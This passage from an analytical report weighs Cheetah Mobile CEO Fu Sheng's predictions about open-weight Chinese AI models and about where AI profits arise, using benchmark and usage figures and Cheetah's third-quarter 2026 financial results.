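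Most other Chinese labs now publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products, according to Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission. In *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), Hugging Face expected open release to remain the dominant approach among Chinese AI organisations for the near future. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that companies abroad, including in the United States, were increasingly adopting Chinese models.

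In June 2025 Fu said open models were strong because a single company could hardly compete with so many "geeks worldwide". Luong describes a similar feedback loop, in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. But most people who adapt Qwen don't help train the next version, which Alibaba still has to do with its own chips and staff. This supports Li's 2024 remark that open models don't improve the way Linux does. Other labs probably contribute more by publishing their methods, as DeepSeek did with R1.

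Closed models' lead over open ones on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, fell from 8.04% in early 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, according to Stanford figures that NetEase cites. In its January 2026 note, OpenAI said many Chinese open-weight models were near the frontier, but American models, the best of which are closed, kept a "meaningful lead" in science and complex reasoning.

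Fu's July 2024 prediction that open models would not fall far behind therefore still looked sound a year and a half later. His stronger claim in March 2025 that they would not be inferior at all is harder to defend. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the job. It makes no difference for a robot that shows visitors around an exhibition hall, but a programmer may well pay for the better model.

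Usage figures fit this. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers can call many companies' models, Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of weekly activity to nearly 30% at their peak in 2025. According to NetEase's commentary, Anthropic's closed Claude models handled more than 60% of programming work, while over half the use of open models was for role-play. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, and its figures exclude companies that run open models on their own servers, the customers Fu cared most about.

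### Who makes the money

On the June 2025 call, Fu repeated his March prediction that very few companies would succeed with models, "maybe" including OpenAI, and added that whoever did best at applications could become a giant. He expected the money to come from subscriptions, because people will pay for software that makes them more productive. In the prepared remarks, he said agents were moving the Chinese industry from building infrastructure to building applications. That view was close to conventional wisdom by January 2026, when DataYuan (2026) reported from Hong Kong that competition had moved from upgrading models to delivering products (*当2026中国AI企业锚向出海,香港这场大会让我们看清了什么*).

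The field had not narrowed much by then. OpenAI's January note described a broad range of Chinese models close to the frontier, and Zhipu, one of their makers, had just listed in Hong Kong. Fu gave no date for his prediction, so this doesn't refute it.

OpenAI's revenue has grown fast, but the company still runs at a loss, which fits Fu's view that making models is a bad business for most companies. However, much of that revenue comes from ChatGPT, which is an application. Fu's division between model companies and application companies leaves out the possibility that one company does both and competes with its own customers.

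Cheetah's own results don't yet show that applications are profitable. *Cheetah Mobile Announces Third Quarter 2026 Unaudited Consolidated Financial Results* (2026) reports net income of 63.4 million yuan, compared with a loss of 11 million a year earlier, but the improvement came mainly from selling a stake in another company. Revenue from robots and related business rose 48.3% to 62.2 million yuan, partly because Cheetah bought the robot-arm maker UFACTORY in July 2025. Total revenue fell 16.1% to 241 million, mostly because Cheetah's advertising agency business shrank.

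In June 2025 Fu expected AI software to bring quick benefits and robots to take longer. So far the robot business has grown faster. Revenue excluding robots and the advertising agency fell to about 152 million yuan, from roughly 171 million a year earlier. That figure includes other services as well as consumer software, so sales of the AI tools may have grown, but not by enough to offset the decline in the rest of it.
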